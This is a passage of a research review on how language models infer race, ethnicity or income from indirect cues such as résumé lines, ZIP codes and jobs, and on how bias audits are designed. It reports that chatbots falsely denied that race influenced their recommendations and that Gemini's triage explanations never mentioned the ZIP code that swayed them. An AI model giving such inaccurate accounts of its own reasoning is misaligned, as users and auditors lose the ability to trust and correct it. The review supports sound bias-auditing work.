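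GPT-4o was also overconfident. In Florida, the probabilities it attached to its answers differed from the actual success rate by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for BISG. A small classifier that Dasanaike trained on labels from a language model was off by only 3, so the models' answers contained most of the information needed for a calibrated estimate.

None of these tests reproduces the restaurant example. In the Reddit study, models recovered locations from free text but were not asked to guess race. The voter files include race, but the model gets the county as a labeled field next to a name, and the name is usually the stronger cue. The dating essays have free text and ethnicity, but nobody measured which details revealed the ethnicity. In all of these tests, a job is either missing or something for the model to guess, and nobody separately measured how much a job contributes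 to a guess about ethnicity.

### Résumés without names

Résumés come closer, because employers often remove only the names from them to prevent discrimination. Researchers disagree about whether the rest still reveals ethnicity.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, built a test for Singapore. They had a model write a résumé for each of 100 real job advertisements and left the lines for languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies blank. They then filled in these lines to suggest a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman, which gave 4,000 versions. A Malay candidate might list Malay and Jawi as languages and volunteer at a mosque.

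Models identified the intended ethnicity almost perfectly, with F1 scores from 0.925 to 0.997. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed members of a group and people wrongly assigned to it. Thirty-two volunteers scored 1.00 on ethnicity once they had seen all four lines.

To find out which lines mattered, Tan and colleagues removed them one at a time, starting with hobbies, then volunteering, activities and finally languages. Gemini 3 Flash's score stayed at about 0.97 or above until only the languages remained, and fell to 0.130 once those were removed too. They conclude that language cues drive the inference of ethnicity.

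The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, that languages are enough. The last step removed the model's only remaining cue, so its score would have collapsed whichever line came last. If the researchers had removed the languages first and kept "mosque volunteering" until the end, volunteering might have looked decisive. When several cues point to the same group, removing any one of them changes little. The cues to sex, by contrast, did not duplicate each other, and the score rose from 0.474 with languages alone to 0.774 with activities added, then 0.861 with volunteering and 0.980 with hobbies.

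The distinction matters because an employer can easily delete a line headed "Languages". In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested the clues that would remain. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, all with the same language line: English, at a professional level. Only a short passage about community work, activities and interests varied. It suggested an Anglo, First Nations (Indigenous Australian), Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, either explicitly, through community involvement, or only faintly. With a neutral version of each, this made 620 résumés. For each résumé, nine models with downloadable weights either named a background or answered "Cannot determine".

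On average, the models correctly guessed the intended background 75.7% of the time. Every model was right every time when the cues were explicit, but with the faintest cues the rate ranged from 8.6% for one model to 69.0% for another. The lowest rate is below the 20% expected from picking one of the five groups at random.

Chen and Xiao make a convincing case that deleting the language line is not enough. But the average of 75.7% means less than it appears to, because it depends on how many explicit, moderate and faint passages the researchers chose to write. The same models would have scored much lower on a set with only faint passages. The nine models were also fairly small, and larger ones might do better on faint cues.

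Neither study shows how much real résumés reveal. Tan and colleagues say they deliberately based their cues on common stereotypes. They also gave each group the same number of résumés, although Singapore is 74.3% Chinese and 9.0% Indian. Real applicants may list both badminton and cooking, or belong to one group and speak the language of another.

In the German study *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) found almost no trace of ethnicity in anonymised résumés. This appears to conflict with the findings above, but the study addressed a different question. The researchers took 30 real but anonymous profiles from a job-matching service and had language models write a résumé for each under 40 different names, half German and half Turkish. They then deleted the names, neutralised gendered job titles and trained a simple classifier to tell the groups apart from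 word counts alone.

The classifier identified ethnicity correctly for 50.0% of ChatGPT's résumés and 52.1% of Gemini's, where random guessing would give 50%. It identified sex correctly for 82.5% of ChatGPT's and 87.7% of Gemini's. The best clue to sex was *Fachkraft* ("specialist"), which German employers use because it is gender-neutral. The models wrote it more often for women. For men, ChatGPT more often wrote *Fachmann*, the masculine form, and Gemini more often wrote *Profi*.

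Only the names differed between the German and Turkish candidates in this experiment. The result therefore reflects how much ethnic information a model adds when it writes, and is little evidence of what a Turkish German applicant's own languages, clubs and volunteering would reveal. A word-counting classifier could also miss patterns that a language model would notice. For both reasons, the study is compatible with the other two. One of the few words associated with Turkish names in ChatGPT's résumés was *Muttersprache* ("mother tongue"), mostly in phrases such as "Turkish (mother tongue)". ChatGPT had been told to fill gaps realistically, and apparently it sometimes inferred a native language from a name.

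### How the question shapes the answer

All these tests ask for a guess, and some press for one. Tan and colleagues told the model to "make a probabilistic best guess based on stereotypes" and to answer "Unsure" only if the résumé had no cues at all. Their prompt included an example in which Italian, Spanish and rugby pointed to a Caucasian man. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) still uses a version of the prompt from the Reddit study, which casts the model as an expert investigator and proposes "a guessing game". *GraphProfiler* (2026) uses nearly the opposite instructions, which forbid guessing from stereotypes, require concrete clues and offer "Unknown" as an answer. A high score under a prompt that presses for a guess is a fair measure of what someone determined to profile people could extract, but a poor measure of what a model would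 guess without being asked.

Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, show how much models will guess about a person when asked, even with no evidence. They gave 18 models 212 questions that contain no information about the person asking, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and told the models to infer that person's sex, race, social status, education and whether they lived in a city. The correct answer was always that the trait couldn't be determined from the question.

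GPT-4.1, Grok-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed almost every time. In the cruise example, a model guessed that the person asking was a woman because she was planning ahead, and White because White people go on more cruises. Across the whole set, models that guessed mostly described a White, educated, high-status city-dweller, usually a man. With only "Black" and "White" to choose from, the answers on race could come from starting with a reasonable base rate and always picking the likelier option. The preference for men is harder to defend this way, since women ask about half of most everyday questions.

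GPT-5 almost always declined to guess. Model size did not explain the difference, and Panda and colleagues got other models to decline far more often just by changing the prompt. How often a model guesses depends partly on its training and partly on the wording of the request. Most people who ask about cruises don't ask the model to guess their traits, and neither GPT-4.1's answers nor GPT-5's refusals establish whether those models would infer those traits unasked.

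## Experiments that change one detail and watch the decision

A researcher can use a changed-cue test to find out whether a model reacts to a cue, without asking it to guess anything. The researcher gives the model an ordinary task, such as advising a patient or screening a job applicant, then repeats the task with one cue changed and the rest of the text identical. Any systematic difference between the decisions must then come from the cue.

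The test shows that a cue affected a decision, but not what the model inferred from the cue. A model could refuse a loan after inferring from a postcode that the applicant is Black, that the applicant is poor, or that houses there are hard to sell.

### From job applications to prompts

Economists used the method on human employers first. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, with names typical of either Black or White Americans. Résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters reported a larger experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the biggest American companies, and found a gap of 1.6 points within employers.

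Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the experiment with 14 language models in place of the employers. Each model received 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name and decided whether each candidate should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. That difference of 510 pairs means it accepted White-named candidates 2.1 percentage points more often. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, two of them only marginally, and four showed no reliable gap in either direction.

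A small gap can hide many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B had the biggest gap in favour of Black names, at 3.0 points, but changing the name changed its decision in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Most of these changes cancelled out. Chance variation can't explain them, because the researchers had set the models to give the same answer every time to the same prompt. The model may have been reacting to particular names as well as to race.

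Some experiments that resemble changed-cue tests measure how models portray groups, which may differ from how they treat a user whose group they have guessed. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) had models invent a character of a given gender, race or political outlook and then make a decision as that character, such as whether to leave home before a possible flood. The characters' choices differed between groups even when the same model gave neutral answers to direct questions about those groups. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the method to everyday life and collected 506 situations in which the characters' choices differed. They searched for such situations and rewrote many that had shown no difference, so the number doesn't indicate how common such situations are. In both studies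 the researchers assigned the identity, and the character's whole description changed with it.

### Same symptoms, different ZIP code

Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, ran a changed-cue test in which the only cue was a place. The prompt described a patient with a two-week headache, blurred vision, nausea most mornings and spots before the eyes. These symptoms can indicate raised pressure inside the skull, which needs urgent examination whoever the patient is. The model had to triage the patient, or decide how urgently they needed care, by recommending the emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care.

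Wong added one sentence giving the patient's ZIP code, using one high-income and one low-income code from each of six urban areas. A chatbot's answers vary randomly, so Wong asked Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 150 times for each code and counted how often it chose the emergency room.

| Area | High-income ZIP code (median household income) | Low-income ZIP code (median household income) | Sent to emergency room, high-income | Sent to emergency room, low-income | Gap in points |
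|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Upper East Side ($159,000) | South Bronx ($24,000) | 60.7% | 76.7% | 16.0 |
| Washington | Georgetown ($141,000) | Ward 7 ($58,000) | 63.3% | 76.0% | 12.7 |
| Bay Area | Palo Alto ($242,000) | East Oakland ($52,000) | 58.0% | 70.7% | 12.7 |
| Houston | West University ($229,000) | Kashmere ($39,000) | 58.0% | 68.0% | 10.0 |
| Philadelphia | Rittenhouse ($100,000) | Fairhill ($31,000) | 72.0% | 82.0% | 10.0 |
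| Chicago | Gold Coast ($126,000) | West Garfield Park ($34,000) | 70.0% | 77.3% | 7.3 |

Overall, Gemini sent 75.1% of patients from low-income ZIP codes to the emergency room and 63.7% of those from high-income ones. The rate was higher for the poorer code in all six pairs. With 150 answers per code, chance alone could easily produce a gap like Chicago's, but if ZIP codes had no effect, all six pairs would differ in that direction only about once in 64 experiments. Wong repeated the test with less randomness in the answers and found a gap of 11.9 points, with Philadelphia as the only exception.

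Poorer patients therefore got the more urgent recommendation. Wong suspects that Gemini recommends the emergency room as the safe choice, on the assumption that these patients will struggle to get a doctor's appointment. The only evidence for this is the direction of the effect. Wong checked 2,100 of Gemini's explanations and found none that mentioned the ZIP code, location, income, cost or access to care. They listed the same warning signs whatever the ZIP code, so a doctor who read one would have no reason to suspect that the address had affected the recommendation.

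#### The two models that showed no effect

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini showed no reliable effect when Wong asked each of them 80 times per ZIP code. The overall gap was −0.1 points for Claude and 2.0 points for GPT, but only two of GPT's six pairs leaned towards the poorer code.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that place doesn't affect the models' decisions. Wong doesn't give the two models' emergency-room rates, but the p-values allow a rough estimate. (A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.) Claude's p-value was 0.31. With 480 answers on each side, a gap as small as 0.1 points can have that p-value only if nearly all the answers were the same, so Claude evidently sent almost every patient to the emergency room. The same calculation gives about 98% for GPT. A low-income ZIP code could hardly have raised rates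 that high, although a high-income one could have lowered them and didn't.

Both models did react when the patient stated their circumstances. Wong replaced the ZIP code with a sentence about insurance, work or housing and asked each version 30 times. Claude sent all the uninsured patients to the emergency room but only 63% of those with private insurance through a job in finance. GPT's rates ranged from 87% to 100%, a difference that Wong considers only suggestive. Gemini's ranged from 23% for patients in "one of the nicer postcodes" to 73% for those who were uninsured or lived in public housing, a spread of 50 points. (Wong's summary table misprints it as 37, which is Claude's figure.) Gemini's emergency room rates varied this much even though it rated the symptoms about equally severe in every case, between 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10.

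#### An instruction to ignore location

Wong also told the models to judge urgency regardless of the patient's occupation, insurance or place of residence. Gemini's ZIP code gap fell from 11.4 to 5.8 points, although it widened in the Bay Area. Part of the fall may have happened because the instruction also told the models to rate urgency by the worst plausible cause of the symptoms. That would probably send more patients from all areas to the emergency room, leaving less room for a gap.

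#### What Gemini may have inferred

The experiment covers one set of symptoms. Wong tried abdominal symptoms in a pilot and learned nothing from it, because every patient was sent to the emergency room.

ZIP codes also differ in more than income. The South Bronx and the Upper East Side, for example, have very different racial make-ups, and Wong did not control for this. Gemini may have reacted to race, to income, to both, or to the reputation of certain districts. Wong argues against reputation, saying the effect is as strong in Houston, Philadelphia and Chicago ZIP codes that few people would recognise, but those three pairs have the smallest gaps. The gaps don't follow income closely either. Washington has the smallest income difference but one of the larger gaps. Six pairs are too few to separate these explanations.

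### Holding income constant

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, largely removed the difference in income. They took 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had denied, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. Four models judged each application twice, once with the real neighbourhood's figures for relative income and minority share, and once with the figures of a mostly White neighbourhood that was in the same metropolitan area and had almost the same relative income. The applicant's own finances did not change.

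Three of the models denied the minority-neighbourhood version more often. The gap was largest for Llama-3.1-8B, which denied 54.7% of the applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York State but 34.0% of the same applications when the neighbourhood was mostly White.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, made almost the same decisions for both versions but gave different reasons for its denials. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave "Other", a reason an applicant can't correct or dispute, in 51.3% of cases for the real neighbourhood and 7.7% for the White one. An auditor who compared only approval rates would have missed this difference. A finance-specialised version of Llama cited credit history more often in some minority neighbourhoods, although the applications contained no information about credit.

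Instructions had mixed effects here too. When Agarwal and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B that the neighbourhood's make-up must not influence its decision, the model's average gap fell from 12.0 to 5.6 points. The gap rose to 14.1 when they gave it the role of an examiner enforcing fair-lending law. No instruction reduced the gap in all four models.

The prompt gave the neighbourhood's minority share as a percentage, so the models did not have to infer who lived there. The experiment shows what a model may do with a base rate, but not whether it would recall it from an address. All four models were also small, and they had no credit scores, which may have led them to give the neighbourhood more weight than a real lender's system would.

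Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, tested what models associate with a place when the prompt gives no statistics. They asked seven models to rate from 1 to 10 how safe it is to walk alone at night in each of 186 neighbourhoods in Chicago and Los Angeles. Some prompts named the neighbourhood and others gave only its latitude and longitude. Most of the models gave almost the same rating everywhere when they had only coordinates, but when the prompt included names, the ratings varied and roughly followed recorded violent crime.

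But adding the name also lowered the rating more in neighbourhoods with a larger Black population in Chicago, or a larger Hispanic population in Los Angeles. In Chicago, crime and the Black share of the population rise together so closely that Nguyen and Lin couldn't separate their effects. In Los Angeles, the link with the Hispanic share remained in all seven models after they accounted for crime and income. It was stronger in models that were better at telling the city's neighbourhoods apart. Hiding the names would remove the stereotype, but also most of the models' information about crime.

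The ratings describe places, and the prompts include no user. Even so, the ratings show that a neighbourhood's name can carry several associations at once, so Gemini's reaction to ZIP codes is hard to attribute to income alone.

### Changing only a job or workplace

Tests that vary a patient's job are harder to find. Two of Wong's statements about circumstances mention work, but both also mention insurance, so neither can show the effect of the job alone. One patient has two jobs and no insurance, and the other has private insurance through a job in finance.

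Employment status comes closer. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* reports how ten models handled digestive complaints when only the patient's description changed. The models' odds of recommending a mental health assessment were 1.48 times as high for patients described as unemployed as for the control group, and 1.49 times as high for those described as low-income. A larger study by Omar and colleagues used 1,000 emergency cases and nine models. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often directed homeless patients to urgent care and more often recommended advanced scans for patients with high incomes. The finding about homeless patients is in the same direction as Wong's result. In both studies, the prompt stated the patient's status outright.

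*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) varies the workplace of a doctor who gives the model an opinion. The doctor persuaded GPT-4o in 6.6% of cases when working at a prestigious academic centre and in 2.8% when working at a rural community hospital. GPT-4o gained 3.2 points from correct advice when it came from the prestigious centre, but lost 3.6 points when the same advice came from the rural hospital. Claude Sonnet 5 gained about equally from both, by 4.2 and 3.6 points.

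*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* changes only the user's profession. The researchers added a line such as "For reference, I am a nurse" to specialist questions, naming a profession that was either relevant or from an unrelated field. Nearly every profession raised the model's internal estimate of the user's expertise when it was relevant to the question. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) presents the same embezzlement case with either a doctor or a receptionist as the defendant. In studies of people, sentences for high-status and low-status defendants differed by about eight months.

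All of these experiments concern status or competence, and a model may have good reason to take a job into account. For example, a nurse who asks about a dose can probably use a more technical answer. None of the experiments tests whether a job changes an answer because of the ethnicity or sex it suggests. A suitable test would compare two jobs with similar pay and status but workforces that differ in ethnicity or sex. It could compare nursing assistants, who are disproportionately Black, with manicurists, who are mostly Asian. The question would have to be about something neither job gives expertise in, such as where to rent a flat.

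### Where to live and where to eat

Recommendations of neighbourhoods or restaurants often have no correct answer to be compared with, and users may want the model to consider their circumstances. In two large 2026 audits of such recommendations, the prompt stated the user's identity, so the models had to infer only what someone with that identity would want.

#### Housing

*The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models for steering, the practice of directing home buyers towards or away from areas because of the buyers' race. The researchers told seven models to act as an estate agent in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York and suggest five ZIP codes to a buyer from out of state. The prompt described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or White, or left out race. For each group, the researchers measured whether the model recommended a ZIP code more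 often when more of its residents belonged to that group.

Seven models, four cities and three groups make 84 combinations. By a count of the published results, 17 of them showed significant steering towards the buyer's own group when race was the only detail given, compared with about two expected by chance. For Black buyers, three of the seven models showed this steering in Los Angeles, and one did in each of the other cities. The strongest correlation was Mistral Large's for Black buyers in Los Angeles, at 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. Judging by its p-value, it was calculated from only about eight ZIP codes.

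The researchers then added preferences, such as a garden or a short commute, and report that this typically increased the number of models that steered. The number of combinations that steered buyers towards their own group stayed at 17, while the number that steered them away from it rose from one to eight. Five of those eight were in Houston, where some models led Black and Hispanic buyers away from areas with many residents of their own group.

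Models could also recommend different areas to families with identical preferences. Some prompts about Chicago described a family that wanted a quiet area with good schools, parks and a sense of community. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directed Black families to mostly Black ZIP codes on the South Side, many of which scored low on an index of income, employment and similar measures. They directed Hispanic and White families, and families whose race the prompt didn't state, mainly to the North Side, where scores were generally higher.

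The results for White buyers are harder to interpret. Samad and colleagues calculated each group's correlation separately, and an earlier audit had found that GPT-4's recommendations to buyers whose race wasn't stated most resembled its recommendations to White buyers. A model could therefore appear to steer White buyers when it is only giving its usual answer. All seven models are now old, and Samad and colleagues point out that people more often reveal their race indirectly in real conversations. Their audit doesn't show how the models would have responded to a buyer who mentioned only a job or a current address.

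#### Restaurants

*Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026) covered 304 neighbourhoods in five American cities. The study used descriptions of 320 users, which varied income, age, sex and whether the user lived in the neighbourhood, but not race. In the most informative part of the study, five models chose ten restaurants for each user from a list of 100 real ones nearby. Every user in a neighbourhood had the same list, so differences between users' recommendations could come only from how the models chose.

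Income made the largest difference. Customers spent on average 117% more per visit at the restaurants the models picked for the richest users than at those picked for the poorest. The models also suggested more expensive restaurants to a "tourist visiting Boston" than to a "resident of Back Bay" with the same income, age and sex.

Recommending cheaper restaurants to people with less money may simply be helpful. To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues gave every user the same budget, generally enough for any restaurant on the list. If affordability explained the differences, they should have disappeared. Eight of the 13 significant differences remained, and the restaurants recommended to the richest users still cost $13.30 more per visit than those recommended to the poorest.

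Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to bias. The budget test rules out affordability as the whole explanation, but richer people may also have different tastes on average, in which case the model could be guessing accurately about the group. Even then, a poorer user who has saved up for a special dinner would get the wrong list.

### When adapting becomes stereotyping

*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) proposes distinguishing personalisation from stereotyping by whether users seem to want the model to consider their identity. People who write "keep in mind, I am Black" when they ask for advice probably do, so adapting to them would count as personalisation. A student who mentions volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities has given a similar hint but hasn't asked for different university recommendations,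 so adapting to that student risks stereotyping.

Their experiment asked seven chatbots of the time to recommend universities, or neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Each prompt stated the user's race, hinted at it through an activity or organisation, hinted at it through dialect, or gave no sign of it. When the prompt stated that the user belonged to a group other than White, the chatbots recommended places with a much larger share of people from that group. Mentioning an associated activity or organisation had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had little or none. The researchers chose the activities and organisations by asking the models which ones they associated with each race, so these hints were probably stronger than those in ordinary conversations.

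They then asked the chatbots whether the user's race had influenced the recommendations. When the prompt had only hinted at race, the chatbots admitted an influence at most 7.7% of the time. GPT-4o's denials that race had played a part were false, although the effect was modest. In those cases, the neighbourhoods it had recommended to Black users were on average 15.9% Black, compared with 12.5% when the prompt gave no sign of race.

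Ignoring identity also treats users unequally, according to Kantharuban and colleagues. White users got much the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, while other users had to reveal theirs to get places with more people like themselves. Their argument depends on users wanting such places. Some do, such as students looking for a historically Black university. Others want good schools or low rent, and a higher share of their own group doesn't make a place better for them.

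*Reading Between the Prompts* sets a similar standard: a model should remember an identity the user has stated and otherwise stay neutral, even when the user's interests fit a stereotype. The researchers tested three small open models on 14,000 scripted conversations in which users asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or teasing from friends. Some users mentioned things people associate with a particular group, such as miso soup with Asian people or beer with men.

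When a user asked directly "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of cases. Indirect requests revealed more. In one conversation, the user mentioned many stereotypically Asian interests but never Korea or any ethnicity. When the user then asked for a story about themselves attending a festival "from my culture", Llama 3.1 8B wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

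Stating an identity helped, but not always. When users gave their gender at the start and then discussed interests associated with another gender, Gemma 2 9B became more likely to answer indirect questions as if the user were of that other gender. The increase ranged from 8 to 26 percentage points, depending on the genders involved. For example, a user who said he was a man and then talked about designing clothes could get advice meant for a woman.

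The festival story shows why a strict ban on guessing would be hard to follow. The user asked for a story about their own culture without naming it, so the model could not write a specific story without choosing a culture. It could have asked which culture they meant.

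## How the design of a test changes its verdict

In the experiment by Kantharuban and colleagues, stating a race changed the chatbots' recommendations far more than hinting at it through dialect. A careful auditor of the same models would therefore have reported a strong effect after testing only stated race, but almost none after testing only dialect.

### One group, four signals

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared such signals in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, choosing questions whose right answer didn't depend on the user's race. They signalled that a user was Black or White through a first name, an earlier conversation by a real member of the group, or an outright statement. As a fourth signal, they translated requests into African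 American English and compared the answers with those to the original wording.

For each request, the researchers measured how far a cue moved the model's answer from the one it gave without a cue. When they used the same kind of cue for Black and White users, the shifts were nearly identical, with a correlation of about 0.98. When they used different kinds of cue for the same group, the correlation was only about 0.66. How users revealed their race therefore affected the advice more than the race itself.

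This made conclusions about bias unstable. Across three kinds of advice and three models, eight of the nine combinations had one cue that favoured Black users and another that favoured White users, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. Tonneau and colleagues also compared each cue's conclusion with the most common one in its combination, and the two differed in 23 of 71 cases (32.4%). Some of these were not reversals, because one of the two conclusions was "no difference". Average outcomes for Black users were between 0.92 and 1.08 times those for White users, and gaps this small change direction easily.

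One reason for the disagreement is that the models often didn't connect the cue with the group. The researchers showed the models the same requests, asked whether the user was Black or White, and told them to answer "Unknown" only if the text contained no signal. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the request contained a Black cue.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
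|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| First name (three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 0.0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation (two sources) | 0.1–1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

In most combinations, a model's own guess about race predicted its advice better than the cue did. But dialect produced larger gaps in OLMo 2's advice than in the other two models' advice, even though OLMo 2 never labeled a dialect user Black. The wording itself probably affected its advice.

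Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, found a similar pattern with seven models and a wider range of tasks. They tested for differences by age, gender and ethnicity in eight tasks, giving 24 combinations of trait and task. Differences were statistically significant in 20 combinations when users stated the trait in their message, in nine when the model was given a real earlier conversation, and in one when the model's background instructions included the user's name. The researchers suggest that models treat a stated trait as a request to personalise. If so, tests with stated traits overestimate the differences for users who never mention their traits.

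#### What this means for places and jobs

Neither team used a place or a job as a cue, but the same problems apply to those cues. If changing a postcode doesn't change the model's answer, the model may not have connected the postcode with a group. A tester can check this by asking the model, in a separate session, to guess the group from the same prompt. If the answer does change, the model may have reacted to something other than race.

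Even a model with perfectly accurate base rates should respond less to a place or job than to a stated race. Suppose a model gives certain advice 10 percentage points more often to users who say they are Black than to users who state another race. If it adjusts that advice in proportion to the probability that a user is Black, moving the user from the Upper East Side (2.7% Black) to Central Harlem (51.8%) would change the rate by only about five points, and changing the user's job from software developer to nursing assistant would change it by about three and a half. Tests that use places and jobs therefore have to detect smaller gaps than tests that state race.

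### When the answer format creates a gap

Chen and Xiao also used their Sydney résumés to test the common practice of showing a model two candidates and asking which is better. When they forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first. In forced comparisons with an Anglo candidate, the selection ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by another's, was 0.39. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of pairs equal, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

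A forced choice shows which candidate a model rates higher, but not by how much. A model that always rated one résumé slightly higher would produce the same ratio as a model that always rated it far higher. When Chen and Xiao asked for scores out of 100 instead, they could rule out any common effect of ethnic background larger than 0.13 points.

The result of their forced comparisons is harder to dismiss. Résumés with a neutral passage about activities and interests won 64.8% of the time, while those that hinted at a background won between 58.8% and 63.4%. Chen and Xiao attribute this to a preference for fuller résumés, but the résumés that hinted at a background contained such a passage too. An employer with one vacancy also has to choose someone, so a small but consistent preference could decide who gets the job. A test of a tool that must pick one candidate should also force a choice,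 show each pair in both orders and report the result as a tie-break.

#### Rating, ranking and being first on the list

Martin Lukk reported in 2026 that models favoured minority applicants for charitable aid when rating applications one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking applications side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and used names to signal race and sex. The models rated single applications, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four applicants.

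None of the 36 comparisons the researchers planned in advance showed a reliable gap after correction for the number of tests. The reversal Lukk had found didn't appear either. For Black applicants in hiring, switching from ranking to rating changed the gap by 0.01 standard deviations, but the margin of error (−0.15 to 0.17) was too wide to rule out a reversal of that size.

The order of the list mattered about as much as the applicants' demographics. Being first had an effect of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The difference is within the margin of error, so the experiment doesn't show that order matters more.

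When four applications were identical except for names that suggested different races, the models gave all four the same rank every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not specific evidence of racial fairness. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on applications of varying quality, which the models never tied, and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and list position.

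The two researchers also describe a mistake they made. Their schedule had put Black names on weaker applications, which had an average rating of 2.96 on a five-point scale under the original instructions, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. As a result, rewording the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

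### Building a test for a place or a job

A good test of place compares pairs of districts that differ in the trait but match on everything else that could reasonably affect the answer. Nguyen and Lin paired Los Angeles neighbourhoods that were at least 50% Hispanic with neighbourhoods that were at most 25% Hispanic and had similar rates of violent crime. All seven models rated the more Hispanic neighbourhoods as less safe across the 28 pairs. In Chicago, where crime and the Black share of the population rise together, they found only eight suitable pairs and no clear result.

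Strict matching also limits what a test can cover. In their mortgage experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found no matching White neighbourhood for about 53% of eligible applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in Texas. Results from matched pairs describe only places that have a counterpart, and those places may not be typical. Nguyen and Lin's pairs also differed in income, which the researchers had to account for in a separate statistical analysis.

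A test needs many pairs because any single name or place has its own associations. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) found that Gemma 3 12B appeared to rate the pain of White men slightly lower than everyone else's when names were the only cue. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the two names used for White men. On a ten-point scale, the model rated other patients' pain 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. A single famous district could distort a test of place in the same way.

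With many pairs, a tester can also count how often the gap goes in the same direction. With only six pairs, as in Wong's ZIP code test, the p-value is 3.1% even if all six agree. With 20 pairs, it is about 4% if 15 agree, so the result can still be significant with a few exceptions.

Cues should vary in strength, because a test with only obvious ones, such as the explicit cues in Chen and Xiao's résumés, can make all models look equally good at guessing. A tester could use districts that range from 3% to 78% Black. If ethnicity drives the model's answers, the gap in those answers should grow with the Black share. Income often changes with the Black share too, so the tester needs to match districts on income at each level.

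#### Placebos and random changes

A placebo comparison changes something that shouldn't matter and measures the gap that appears anyway. For a place cue, it could compare two districts with the same income and ethnic make-up but different names. When Nguyen and Lin's prompts gave only coordinates, six of the seven models showed no gap between the matched Los Angeles neighbourhoods. The researchers also moved names to the wrong city, asking GPT-4o-mini about, for example, "the Englewood neighborhood of Los Angeles", when Englewood is in Chicago. The ratings still closely followed those for the original city, with a correlation of 0.89.

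The simplest placebo test is to send the same prompt twice. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated patients in *Instability Floors* and found that a model's decision changed in 8.7% of repeat pairs. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. A tester who changes a postcode and sees 9% of decisions change may therefore be seeing only random variation.

However, the cue may still have an effect even if decisions change no more often when the cue changes than when the same prompt is repeated. Suppose a model sends patients from one district to the emergency room 60% of the time and patients from another 70% of the time. Two answers about the same district will differ 48% of the time for the first district and 42% for the second, an average of 45%. Two answers about different districts will differ 46% of the time. The ten-point gap adds only one point to the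 rate of changed decisions because the increase equals the square of the gap (0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01), as Bellibatlu and colleagues show.

The direction of the changes is much more revealing than their total. In about 28 out of 100 such pairs, the model will send only the second district's patient to the emergency room, and in about 18 it will send only the first's. Testers should compare these two numbers instead of adding them.

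#### Many tests, and what to measure

Testing many groups, tasks and models at once produces false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, 36 independent tests of a model with no bias would give at least one significant result 84% of the time. Corrections for multiple testing require stronger evidence from each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons, of which 25 were significant at the 5% threshold, but none remained significant after correction across the whole study. If they had published only those 25, their results could have looked alarming.

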